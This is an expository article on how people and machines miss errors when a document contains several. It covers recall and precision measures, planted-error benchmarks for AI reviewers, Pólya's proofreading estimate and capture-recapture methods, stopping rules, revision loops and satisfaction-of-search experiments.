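# How people and machines miss errors when a document contains several

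## What it means to find the errors in a document

Error detection means examining a document, program or proof and identifying what is wrong with it. Proofreaders, auditors, referees and code reviewers do this as part of their work. Compilers and test suites do some of it automatically, and language models, the programs behind chatbots, increasingly do it for texts written by people or other models. A document can contain several errors, and a checker who finds one may miss others. Experiments can test whether one error makes another harder to find, but the result depends heavily on what the experimenter counts.

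Suppose a council officer writes a one-page report on the town's swimming pool. The officer gives 12,400 visits for 2023 and 13,640 for 2024 and calls the increase 12%, but it is 10%. The running costs are £310,000 in the text and £301,000 in the table. The officer writes that the pool opened in 1974, but it opened in 1947, and treats a survey of people leaving the pool as evidence of what all residents want. The roof repair is scheduled for June, a month before the council chooses a builder. Each of these five faults is a defect, one identifiable thing that a correct version would not have. A colleague reads the page and reports four problems: the percentage, the costs, the roof, and a figure for average daily attendance that is in fact correct.

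The colleague is the verifier here, though a verifier can also be a program or a language model. One complete reading is a pass. Recall is the share of the defects present that the verifier finds. The colleague found three of five, so recall is 60%. Precision is the share of reported defects that are real. Three of the colleague's four were real, so precision is 75%. The fourth, the complaint about attendance, is a false alarm. Many studies combine recall and precision into a single score called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The colleague's F1 is 0.67.

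Two other measures describe the material. Error density is the number of defects per unit of text, here five per page. Prevalence is the share of inspected documents that contain any defect. If 8 of the council's 20 reports are faulty, prevalence is 40%, however many defects each of the eight contains. The all-found rate is the share of documents in which the verifier finds every defect. The pool report lowers this rate as much as a report in which the colleague had found nothing.

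Even recall is ambiguous when documents contain different numbers of defects. A reader who finds the only defect in one report and two of five in another has found three of six, or 50%. Averaging the recall for each report (100% and 40%) gives 70%, because both reports count equally.

### One defect or five

Suppose a verifier catches each defect with probability 0.6, independently of the others. In a report with one defect, average recall and the all-found rate are both 60%. In a report with five, average recall is still 60%, but the all-found rate falls to 0.6⁵, or about 8%, because the verifier has to catch all five.

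| Defects in the document | Average number missed | Average recall | Chance of finding at least one | All-found rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 60% | 84% | 36% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 60% | 94% | 22% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |

The verifier catches each defect at the same rate in every row. Multiplying those rates is enough to make the all-found rate fall as defects are added, so the fall doesn't prove that defects interfere with one another. To find every defect in 90% of the five-defect reports, a verifier would need to catch each one about 98% of the time. The 8% figure assumes that each defect is caught or missed independently of the others. If 60% of readers caught every defect and the rest caught none, the all-found rate would be 60% for any number of defects.

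The claim that checkers "miss more" in a bad document may mean that they overlook more defects in total. This is almost certain to be true, and in the table the number rises from 0.4 to 2.0 with no change in skill. The claim may also mean that the document is less likely to be free of defects after the check, which also follows from the arithmetic. Or it may mean that each defect is less likely to be found than it would be alone. Only this last meaning is about interference, and only recall tests it directly.

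The choice of measure also affects how easily an experiment can detect an effect. Suppose the verifier's chance of finding each defect drops from 0.6 when it is the only one in a report to 0.5 when there are five. Over 100 reports with five defects each, the verifier would find about 250 of the 500 defects instead of 300, which is hard to overlook. The number of reports in which it found every defect would fall from about eight to about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

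To test whether other errors in a document affect the detection of a given defect, researchers can put that defect into two copies, alone in one and with others in the second. Comparing recall on bad documents with recall on good ones is a weaker test, because the defects in a bad document may be harder to see. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, came close to the two-copy design. They planted twelve errors per paper in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, but spread them over three copies, four to a copy, to keep the error density nearer to that of a real paper. As they acknowledge, only copies with a single error could show whether the presence of other errors matters, and those were beyond their budget.

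Rejecting a document is much easier than finding what is wrong with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of expert-checked solutions to hard problems, that research on supervising AI has mostly tested whether a judge rejects a flawed answer, and far less often whether the judge identifies the flaw. A score based on rejection improves as the number of defects grows, even though finding them all becomes less likely. With ten defects and a 0.6 chance of catching each, a verifier would have grounds to reject almost every document but would find all ten defects in fewer than one in a hundred.

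### Long, fluent and wrong in several places

These distinctions matter in practice for machine-generated work. Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test on 100 tasks in which the best system reached 68% for factual accuracy and 65% for citation quality. Inside these systems, material passes through several language-model agents in turn. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone in which both content and citations can be corrupted.

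An error can be a small part of an otherwise correct sentence. *DeepFact* (2026) gives the example of a machine-written sentence that describes three question sets as tests of multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. The sentence gives the correct names of the sets and correctly describes how the answers were scored. A language model marked the sentence as supported, but a human checker marked it as contradictory because one of the sets, Natural Questions, consists largely of questions that don't require combining facts.

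Errors are also harder to catch when there are more papers to check. Submissions to three large AI conferences rose from a combined 17,051 in 2020 to an estimated 73,883 in 2026, according to Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. They do not attribute the whole rise to AI, but they expect human checking not to keep pace with automated writing.

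### Planted and natural errors

To calculate recall, one must know which errors a document contains. One way is to collect natural errors, which arose in ordinary work and were later confirmed. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* for SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had admitted. These errors are not artificial, but the set includes only those that a reader or author noticed. It is also of limited use for studying several errors at once, because 76 of the 83 papers have a single listed error, six have two and one has three.

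The alternative is to plant errors, as software engineers have done since the 1970s. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the work. A program picks out equations, claims and descriptions of experiments that could carry an error, and a language model rewrites some of them and explains why each new version is wrong. Further checks discard edits that break the text, look like typos or turn out not to be errors. The researchers examined 40 of the remaining errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. If those proportions hold for the whole set, a faultless verifier would score between 82.5% and 95%.

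Planting errors lets the experimenter control their number, kind and place, and it is the only practical way to put the same error into a document both alone and alongside others. But planted errors may be unlike natural ones, partly because the experimenter largely chooses how difficult they are. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and found the first set too easy to distinguish between the systems. Deleting material, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure, produced harder errors.

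Where researchers have compared planted or artificial errors with naturally occurring ones, the planted or artificial errors have usually been tidier or easier to detect. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human judges mistook 164 of 196 machine-made faulty programs for students' work. Yet the machine's faults were mostly clean, single mistakes in a condition or a boundary, while 28.3% of the real students' programs fitted none of the named categories. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using systems that answer questions by querying a database. A confidence score held back every answer with any of four kinds of planted error and 70–90% of those with four other kinds, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself. The figures for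 planted errors overstate how well the score detected them, because it had already held back at least a third of the same answers before the errors were added.

Detection rates also differ, though by less, between kinds of artificial error. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that check citations, GPT-5.1 detected 66% of the false references that a language model had invented and 85% of those made by altering real ones. No one has tested whether either kind matches the false references in actual papers. Recall on planted errors is therefore better evidence for comparing conditions, such as one error against five, than for predicting how much a check will find in ordinary work.

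### Matching findings to defects

After a verifier returns comments, somebody has to decide which defect each one refers to. If the colleague had written that the sentence about visits "reads oddly", the comment would point to the right place without identifying the wrong percentage. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used a points system to match comments to errors in 30 documents with five planted errors each. A comment earns three points for naming the exact line, or one for coming within five lines. It earns up to four more for sharing keywords with the description of the error, and one for naming the right type. Two points are enough for a match, and each error counts only once per review. "Reads oddly" would therefore pass on location alone, a weakness that Song admits. A rule based on location can also miss correct comments about omissions, because a deleted sentence leaves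 no line to point to.

Nguyen and colleagues count an error as found only if the comment quotes roughly the altered passage and a language model then judges that the explanation concerns the same error. Zubeldia and colleagues have three models from different companies judge each case and take the majority verdict.

When an error occupies a stretch of text, the scoring rule must specify how much overlap counts as finding it. *Mycelium* (2026) notes that this choice matters when annotators could reasonably draw the error's boundaries in several places. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), on language models that evaluate translations, compares three rules. For example, a verifier might mark 40 characters, ten of which fall inside a faulty phrase of 20 characters. If any overlap suffices, the mark earns full credit for both precision and recall. If credit is proportional, it earns 10/40 for precision and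 10/20 for recall. Under the third rule, a language model decides whether the verifier's mark and the annotator's describe the same error, even if their boundaries differ.

Scores produced under different grading rules should not be ranked together. Jayaram and colleagues reused part of the SPOT collection with a grader that accepts any logically equivalent description of an error, and they warn against comparing their figures with the original ones. Scores also depend on which output the grader reads. In *ProReviewer* (2026), a study of a system that writes peer reviews, some errors counted as missed appeared in the system's working log but not in its final review.

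Scoring by counts alone, without matching reported errors to real ones, can mislead badly. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, told GPT-4o that a passage with four errors had six. The model reported six errors, of which one was real and five were invented. Comparing only the totals gives four hits and two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.8. Matching the errors one by one gives a recall of one in four, a precision of one in six and an F1 of 0.2.

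### Real errors that count as false alarms

Planting errors can also distort the scores, especially precision, because the document may have had errors of its own. Suppose an experimenter made the pool report by adding five defects to an older version in which the attendance figure was already wrong. The colleague's complaint about that figure is then correct, but the error is not on the experimenter's list. The official score is three of five for recall and three of four for precision, while the true values are four of six and four of four.

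Song says plainly that the scoring counts a correct report of an older defect as a false alarm. Son and colleagues also treat the SPOT list as complete when scoring, because their case studies made unlisted genuine errors look very unlikely. Litvak does not report precision. The best system in Litvak's test, GPT-5.5, made 512 comments and caught 71 of the 100 planted errors. Counting all the other comments as wrong would put its precision at about 14%, but nobody had examined the original papers for faults, so the true figure could be far higher. Nguyen and colleagues face the same problem, since only an expert can tell whether a comment on an untouched passage has identified a real error.

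Zubeldia and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also running every reviewer on copies without planted errors and having language models and mechanical checks judge the objections. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. The rest were either confirmed or open to argument, so a paper without planted errors could still contain errors. This complicates any comparison between one error and several. If a paper already contains three errors, planting one in one copy and five in another results in a comparison of four errors with eight, instead of one with five.

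## Probability models of what is missed

In ordinary work nobody has a complete list of a document's errors, so nobody can calculate recall directly. A partial substitute is to compare the errors two readers found. The more their lists overlap, the fewer errors probably remain. Probability models use this overlap to estimate the number remaining. They also predict how much another reading will find, when further readings stop being worth doing, and what happens when somebody corrects the document between readings. The simplest models assume that each detection is independent of the others. If a real checker does worse than such a model predicts, errors may be interfering with each other's detection, but the model may also be wrong for a more ordinary reason.

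### Two readers and the errors neither found

The best-known model comes from the mathematician George Pólya's one-page note *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976). It estimates how many misprints two people both miss when they read the same proofs without consulting each other. The first reader finds A misprints, the second finds B, and C misprints appear on both lists.

Let M be the unknown total, p the first reader's chance of noticing any given misprint, and q the second reader's. On average the first reader finds Mp misprints and the second finds Mq. If the readers are independent, both notice a given misprint with probability pq, so on average they have Mpq in common. Pólya treats the actual counts as close to these averages:

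A ≈ Mp, B ≈ Mq, C ≈ Mpq

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels p and q, leaving M ≈ AB/C. Together the readers found A + B − C different misprints, since the shared ones would otherwise count twice. Subtracting this from AB/C gives an estimate of (A − C)(B − C)/C misprints that neither found.

In an example from Plus Magazine, one reader finds 32 mistakes, the other finds 23, and 16 of these are the same. The estimated total is 32 × 23/16 = 46. Together the readers have found 39, so about seven remain. The counts also give an estimate of each reader's recall. The first reader found 16 of the second's 23 mistakes, or about 70%, and the second found 16 of the first's 32, or 50%.

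Pólya calls the independence of the two readers an "essential assumption". It fails if they confer, or if the second can see the first's marks. The derivation also assumes that each reader is equally likely to notice any misprint, whatever its kind, though one reader may be more skilled than the other.

However, the formula does not require the errors to be independent of each other. Suppose that a crowded page lowers each reader's recall from 60% to 30%. If the page has 100 errors, each reader finds about 30, both readers find about nine of the same ones, and the estimate is still about 100. The counts give the correct recall of 30%, but they would be the same if the readers also had 30% recall on a cleaner page, so an accurate Pólya estimate is not evidence against interference.

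According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, readers of the journal pointed out that Deming and Chandra Sekar had derived the formula before Pólya, in 1949, and that demographers used it to estimate numbers of births and deaths. Another reader noted that it gives no answer when the lists have nothing in common, because C is then zero. This is a risk in short documents. If two readers, each with 60% recall, check the swimming-pool report with its five defects, there is an 11% chance that they find none in common. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives Chapman's variant, which avoids the problem: (A + 1)(B + 1)/(C + 1) − 1. For the Plus Magazine figures it gives 45.6 instead of 46.

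Pólya's argument relies on the counts being close to their averages. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that if the assumptions hold, the estimate will usually be close to the truth for texts with enough errors. For two readers who each catch 60% of the errors, the proof gives no assurance that the estimate will be within 20% of the true number until the text contains about 7,000 errors. In practice the formula does far better. The usual large-sample approximation gives a standard error of about seven for a text with 100 errors.

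### Easy errors and hard ones

Assuming that all errors are equally hard to catch is a bigger problem. Suppose a text has 50 easy errors, such as doubled words, and 50 hard ones, such as references to the wrong equation. Each reader has a 0.9 chance of catching each easy error and a 0.1 chance of catching each hard one. On average, a reader finds 45 easy errors and five hard ones, or 50 in all. Two independent readers both find an average of 50 × 0.9² = 40.5 easy errors and 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 hard ones, or 41 in all. Together they find 50 + 50 − 41 = 59 different errors.

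Pólya's formula then gives 50 × 50/41, or about 61 errors in total, which implies that only two remain. In fact 41 remain, and nearly all of them are hard. Each reader also found 41 of the other's 50 errors, which suggests a recall of 82%, but their true recall is 50%.

The arithmetic is the same when one person reads the text twice, provided that the second reading is independent of the first. The first pass leaves five easy errors and 45 hard ones. The second catches 4.5 of each on average, which is nine out of 50, or 18%. The catch rate falls from 50% to 18% because the first pass removed most of the easy errors. In the model, the reader has the same chance of catching any particular error on both passes, so the rate can fall this much even if the reader is neither tired nor distracted by the errors already found.

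| Passes completed | Errors left if each has a 0.5 chance of detection | Errors left if half have a 0.9 chance and half 0.1 | Share of remaining errors caught by the latest pass, mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 25 | 41 | 18% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 36.5 | 11% |
| 4 | 6.3 | 32.8 | 10% |

More generally, the average overlap is M times the average of pq over all the errors. If the same errors are hard for both readers, the average of pq is larger than the product of the two average recalls, and the estimate comes out too low. If the readers have opposite strengths, the estimate comes out too high. Suppose one reader catches 90% of the arithmetical errors and 10% of the verbal ones, while the other does the reverse. With 50 errors of each kind, each reader again finds 50, but they have only nine in common. The formula gives 278 errors, although there are only 100 and the readers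 have found 91 of them.

Measured detection rates vary widely between kinds of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. The better one, Pixtral-Large, caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, but only 20% to 36% of contradictory numbers. Neither model caught any case in which the text reversed the direction of a trend. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, the systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Errors that no reader can detect never enter A, B or C, so no estimate based on overlap can include them. Song found that reports from two runs of the same language model overlapped more than reports from different models, so two such runs are a doubtful basis for an estimate of this kind.

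One remedy is to apply the formula to each kind of error separately. In the first example, this gives 45 × 45/40.5 = 50 for the easy errors and 5 × 5/0.5 = 50 for the hard ones, which are both correct. But 0.5 is only the average number of hard errors that both readers find. In about 60% of cases they would have none in common, and the formula would give no answer for the hard errors, which matter most.

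### Estimating what software inspectors leave behind

Biologists use the same calculation to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. This method is called capture-recapture, and AB/C is known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. In software inspection, several people separately look for defects in a design or program. Each inspector's list acts as a catch, and a defect that two inspectors report is a recapture.

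*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the method in software to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting defects before testing. If a tester finds 16 of 20 planted defects and 24 natural ones, the estimated number of natural defects is 24 × 20/16 = 30, so six remain. The estimate is too low if planted defects are easier to find than natural ones, and Musa and colleagues later argued that they are much easier to find. If the tester found only half of the natural defects, there were 48 of them and 24 remain. In 1973 Basin replaced the planted defects with a second tester, and in the early 1990s Eick and colleagues applied the method to inspections. They had no document with a known number of defects, so they checked the estimates by asking the inspectors whether they seemed plausible.

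Later researchers borrowed more complex models from biology. One allows inspectors to differ in skill, another allows defects to differ in difficulty, and a third allows both. A common estimator for unequal difficulty, the jackknife, uses the number of defects that only one inspector found. Its simplest version multiplies that number by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of inspectors, and adds the result to the total number of defects found. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, two readers find 59, and 18 of these appear on only one list. The jackknife estimate is 59 + 18 × 1/2 = 68, which is closer to the true 100 than Pólya's 61 but still far too low. With four readers, the estimate rises to about 78.

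Briand and colleagues tested six estimators on records from experiments with professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Six to eight inspectors had read each requirements document, which ran 16 to 27 pages and contained 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more inspectors and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met the researchers' standard of a typical error within 20% and no extreme outliers. The jackknife did best with three inspectors, but its estimates were typically 27% too low. With four or more, the estimators that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had the smallest typical errors, and the researchers recommended the jackknife.

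The same study also varied the number of defects from six to 24 and found that the typical error of the estimates changed little once there were about a dozen. The researchers did this by randomly leaving defects out of the existing inspection records, so nobody read a document with fewer defects. The result therefore does not show whether error density affects how well inspectors find defects. The researchers assumed that an inspector's chance of finding a defect does not depend on how many others are present, and justified this by saying that the defects had been put into the documents independently. That rules out some connections between the defects themselves, but an inspector who has just found ten defects might still look less carefully for the eleventh.

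Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also got estimates that were too low in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and tried to correct them by sorting the errors. According to Briand and colleagues, the experiment used a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors. Separating the errors that more than 40% of readers had found from the rest improved the estimate, though it remained too low. Separating those that exactly one reader had found made it too high. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife but that there was little experience of using it in practice.

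False alarms raise the estimate. In wildlife surveys that identify animals from genetic samples, a laboratory error can create a "ghost", an apparent animal that is never caught again. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* explains that ghosts add to the number of marked animals but not to the overlap. False reports do the same in a document. Suppose two readers each find 60 of 100 errors, sharing 36, and each adds 20 false alarms that the other does not. The estimate rises from 100 to 80 × 80/36, or about 178. The NASA study avoided this problem because the researchers knew all the defects in advance. In ordinary use, false alarms and unequal difficulty can partly cancel out, so the estimate may look plausible even when both distort it greatly.

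### When to stop reading

Estimating how many errors remain helps someone decide whether to proofread again. In 1982, Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky modeled this decision by assigning a cost c₁ to each reading and a cost c₂ to each undetected misprint. They assumed that the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events scattered at random, with a known average of λ. They also assumed that each reading catches each remaining misprint with the same probability p.

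After n readings, the expected number of misprints left is λ(1 − p)ⁿ. The next reading should catch a fraction p of these, and it is worth doing only if the expected saving, at c₂ per misprint caught, is more than the reading's cost, c₁. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* shows that the best rule is to stop at the first n for which λp(1 − p)ⁿ is no greater than c₁/c₂.

Suppose a text contains 20 errors on average, each reading catches half of those that remain, a reading costs £30 and each missed error costs £20. The ratio c₁/c₂ is 1.5, so a reading is worth its cost only if it should find more than 1.5 errors. The first reading should find ten errors, the second five, the third 2.5 and the fourth 1.25. The reader therefore stops after three, with 2.5 errors left on average.

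The rule sets the number of readings before the first one begins. Finding 30 errors instead of ten doesn't change it, because in a Poisson model with a known average, the number of errors left doesn't depend on the number found. Ferguson and Hardwick (1989) showed in *Stopping rules for proofreading* that this remains true when the chance of detection changes from one reading to the next. They also studied a binomial model, in which a text has a fixed number of places where an error could occur. Each error found then leaves one fewer place for another, so finding many errors is a reason to expect fewer in the rest.

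In practice, a checker seldom knows beforehand how bad a document is, so finding many errors suggests that many remain. Suppose half of all drafts average two errors, the other half average 20, and a reading catches half of the errors present. If the first pass finds eight errors, the draft is almost certainly from the worse group, and about ten remain. If it finds only one, the draft is almost certainly from the better group, and about one remains. A rule based on the overall average of 11 would predict 5.5 remaining errors in both cases.

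Dalal and Mallows (1988) proposed a rule for software testing that depends on the number of bugs found. As *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains, testing reveals each bug after a random time, at a rate μ. If testing costs f per day and finding a bug before release saves c, testing should stop on the first day t when (f/c)(e^(μt) − 1)/μ is at least the number of bugs found. Suppose μ is 0.1 per day and a day of testing costs half of what finding a bug saves. A team that has found eight bugs can stop after about ten days, but one that has found 30 should continue until nearly day 20. Both teams stop when about five bugs are likely to remain, because finding the next one would then cost as much as it saves.

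Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, objected that Yang and colleagues had treated all misprints as equally easy to detect. The transposed letters in "adn" are much easier to notice than a misspelling in the title of a German journal. When p varies between errors, λ(1 − p)ⁿ with the average value of p always underestimates the number left. Tierney calculated the size of the underestimate for several distributions of difficulty. In the worst case, where a reading catches 90% of errors on average, the true average number left after four readings was 22 times the estimate. Both numbers were small, though. In a text that began with 1,000 errors, the formula predicts 0.1 left and the true average is 2.2. The standard deviation of p in that case was about 0.10, not 0.05 as Tierney's table states.

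Unequal difficulty also changes the best number of readings. Tierney's corrected rule averages p(1 − p)ⁿ over the errors before comparing the expected saving with the cost. Take the same 20 errors and the same costs, but let half the errors have a 0.9 chance of detection and half a 0.1 chance. The first reading should still find ten errors. The second should find 1.8, just enough to justify its cost, and the third only 0.9, which is too few. The reader should therefore stop after two readings instead of three, even though 8.2 errors remain instead of 2.5, because more readings of the same kind are a poor way to find hard errors. A reader who followed the original rule would make a third reading and expect 2.5 errors to remain, but on average 7.3 would.

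Distributed Proofreaders, whose volunteers correct the text of scanned books, considered using Ferguson and Hardwick's method to judge how thoroughly its volunteers had checked a page. Its *Confidence in Page Algorithm* says the method would have to account for differences in how hard errors are to find, how skilled volunteers are, and how common each kind of error is. Somebody would also have to decide how much a missed error matters.

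Software teams have simpler options. Briand and colleagues describe inspections in which the participants decide for themselves whether another reading is necessary. They also cite a study in which inspectors' estimates of the share of defects they had found were correct on average. Other teams compare the number of defects found with past results, but a low number may mean either a good document or a careless inspection.

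### Why precision rises with error density

The models so far concern errors that readers miss. False alarms also depend on error density, so the same verifier can look excellent in one test and poor in another. Suppose a document contains 100 statements, and a verifier reports each faulty statement with probability 0.6 and each correct one with probability 0.02, regardless of the other statements.

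With one faulty statement, the verifier reports an average of 0.6 real defects and about two false alarms (99 × 0.02), so fewer than a quarter of its reports are real. With 20 faulty statements, it reports an average of 12 real defects and 1.6 false alarms, so almost nine in ten reports are real.

| Faulty statements out of 100 | Real defects reported | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
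| 1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 60% | 23% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 60% | 61% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 60% | 77% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 60% | 88% | 0.71 |

If d is the share of statements that are faulty, r is recall and a is the chance of a false alarm on a correct statement, precision is rd/(rd + a(1 − d)). Each quantity is an average over many documents. Precision rises with d even when r and a stay the same, and in a document with no errors every report is a false alarm.

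A verifier will therefore seem more precise in an experiment with five planted errors per document than it would on drafts with one error each. F1 also rises, because it includes precision. In the table, F1 doubles between one faulty statement and 20, while recall stays the same. Comparing F1 across error densities could therefore make it look as if the presence of some errors helps a verifier find others, or could hide a real fall in recall.

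These figures depend on a constant false-alarm rate. A reader who grows suspicious after finding several errors may start to query correct statements, so precision could fall as the number of errors rises. Recall can fall if a reviewer makes the same number of comments on every document. A reviewer who always lists five problems can have no more than 50% recall when there are ten, even after noticing all ten.

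### Checking, repairing and checking again

False alarms waste time, and acting on one can make a correct statement wrong. A correction to a real defect can also fail or introduce a new defect, and is then called a bad fix. False alarms and bad fixes both matter in a revision loop, in which a person or program repeatedly checks and revises a document until a stopping rule applies.

A simple model follows the number of defects from one pass to the next. Let N(k) be the average number after k passes. The verifier finds a share p of them, so someone attempts pN(k) repairs. A share f of these succeed, and each attempt brings in g new defects on average. Needless edits add another b defects per pass. The defects that remain are the old ones, minus successful repairs, plus the new ones:

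N(k + 1) = N(k) − pfN(k) + pgN(k) + b = N(k)[1 − p(f − g)] + b

Suppose a report begins with 20 defects. In each pass, the verifier finds half of the defects, 90% of repairs succeed, and one repair in ten creates a new defect. The verifier also raises two false alarms per pass, and a quarter of the resulting edits create a defect, so b is 0.5. Each pass then multiplies the number of defects by 0.6 and adds 0.5. The average falls from 20 to 12.5, then 8.0, then 5.3. It eventually levels off near N = b/[p(f − g)] = 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, where the loop creates defects as fast as it removes them.

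| Change to the example | After 1 pass | After 3 passes | Eventual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0.5, f = 0.9, g = 0.1) | 12.5 | 5.3 | 1.25 |
| Verifier finds only 10% (p = 0.1) | 18.9 | 17.0 | 6.25 |
| Poor repairs (f = 0.5, g = 0.4) | 19.5 | 18.6 | 10 |
| Repairs create as many defects as they remove (f = g = 0.5) | 20.5 | 21.5 | Rises by 0.5 per pass |
| Repairs create more than they remove (f = 0.5, g = 0.7) | 22.5 | 28.3 | Rises ever faster |

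The loop can reduce the number of defects only if f is greater than g. If they are equal and there are no needless edits, the number stays the same on average however long the loop runs. When g is greater than f, a better verifier does not help, because it leads to more harmful repairs. Even a loop with good repairs adds defects, on average, to documents that start with fewer defects than the average the loop eventually reaches. In the original example, a report with one defect has an average of 1.1 after a pass, and a perfect report has an average of 0.5.

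Later passes also produce a higher proportion of false alarms. In the first pass the verifier finds ten defects and raises two false alarms, a precision of 83%. When 1.25 defects remain, it finds about 0.6 and still raises two false alarms, so precision falls to 24% and an editor should reject most of the reports. The document may still contain defects when the verifier reports nothing. With two defects left and a recall of 50%, a pass has a one-in-four chance of missing both.

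Like Pólya's formula, the recurrence has the weakness of giving every defect the same chance of detection. Suppose instead that ten of the original 20 defects have a 0.9 chance and ten have a 0.1 chance, and that new defects are also half easy and half hard. The first pass still leaves an average of 12.5 defects, but the second leaves 10.3 rather than the 8.0 expected with equal chances, and the third leaves 9.4 rather than 5.3. Someone judging by the first pass would therefore greatly overestimate the improvement from the next two. The average eventually falls to about 3.5, but the loop takes dozens of passes to approach that level.

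Interference between errors would have the opposite effect. If a crowded document lowers recall, p should rise as the loop removes defects, and later passes should do better than the recurrence predicts. The same would happen if repairing one defect exposed another that it had been masking. Unequal difficulty and interference can occur together, and separating them requires the two-copy design because the number of errors found in each pass is not enough.

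## Visual search experiments: missing the second target after finding the first

Interference is easiest to test with pictures, because an experimenter can add a second target to an image and leave everything else unchanged. The research began with X-rays. In 1962 the radiologist William Tuddenham suggested that a reader who finds one abnormality may feel satisfied with that explanation of the image, stop looking and miss the others. A 1967 book by Smith called this "satisfaction of search", but nobody tested the idea for about 30 years, according to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021). Many researchers now use the term "subsequent search miss" for a failure to find a target because the searcher has already found another in the same image. This term doesn't assume why the first find causes the miss. Adamo and colleagues cite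 an estimate that such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of error in reading X-rays.

### The same target, alone and beside another

Berbaum and colleagues set the standard design for these experiments in radiology in 1990. They took chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality and added a simulated lung nodule (a small round spot) to a copy of each. Radiologists said whether each image showed an abnormality and how confident they were. They were worse at detecting the original abnormality in the copies with the nodule. Later studies found the same effect in X-rays of the chest, abdomen and skeleton, and in scans of patients with several injuries.

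Fleck, Samei and Mitroff showed in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"* (2010), with ten experiments, that the effect also occurs when untrained people search non-medical images. In the usual laboratory version, people look for T shapes among L shapes on a screen. Some Ts are dark and easy to notice, while others are pale and hard to notice. A display may contain a pale T, a dark T or both, and researchers compare how often people find the pale one with and without the dark one.

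Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, made the task more like reading an X-ray. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests, using a program to place an easy face where it stood out and a hard face where it blended in. Each of the 36 scenes had three versions, with the easy face, the hard face or both. Each of the 60 untrained participants saw only one version of a scene, clicked on every face they noticed and decided when to stop searching. They found the easy face 95% of the time, whether or not the hard one was there. They found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone, but only 48.1% of the time when the easy face was also there.

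Without interference, participants should have found both faces in about 55% of the two-face scenes (0.95 × 0.583), but they found both in only 47%. Average recall in those scenes fell less, from an expected 77% to 72%, because the easy face was as easy to find as before. Eighteen radiologists took a shorter version of the test, and their detection of the hard face fell from 68.5% to 50.0%. This drop was larger than the novices', but the group was too small to establish a real difference.

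### How the choice of trials can create an effect

Tuddenham's idea was about the effect of finding a target, so most psychologists have counted only the two-target trials on which the searcher found the easy target first. Including the other two-target trials would dilute any such effect.

However, this selection can produce an effect where none exists. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) gives an example with a hard target that people find 65% of the time and an easy one that they find 90% of the time, independently of each other. In 1,000 two-target trials, people should find both targets in 585 and only the easy one in 315. If they find the easy one first in 80% of the 585 trials, or 468, the usual calculation gives 468 / (468 + 315), or about 60%. This is lower than the 65% for the hard target alone, so it looks like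 interference, although the example contains none.

The difference comes from the 117 trials on which people found the hard target first. The target was probably easier than usual to spot on those trials, and the calculation excludes them but keeps similar trials in the single-target results. The bias is larger when people often find the hard target first, and when it has a low detection rate.

Becker and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the rate that the same selection would produce if the targets did not interfere. In their two experiments, with a total of 59 students, the usual method showed a significant effect. After the correction there was none, and the data favored the absence of an effect by more than four to one. When they corrected another laboratory's results, the effect fell from 1.63 standard deviations to 0.79 or 0.95, depending on how they made the correction.

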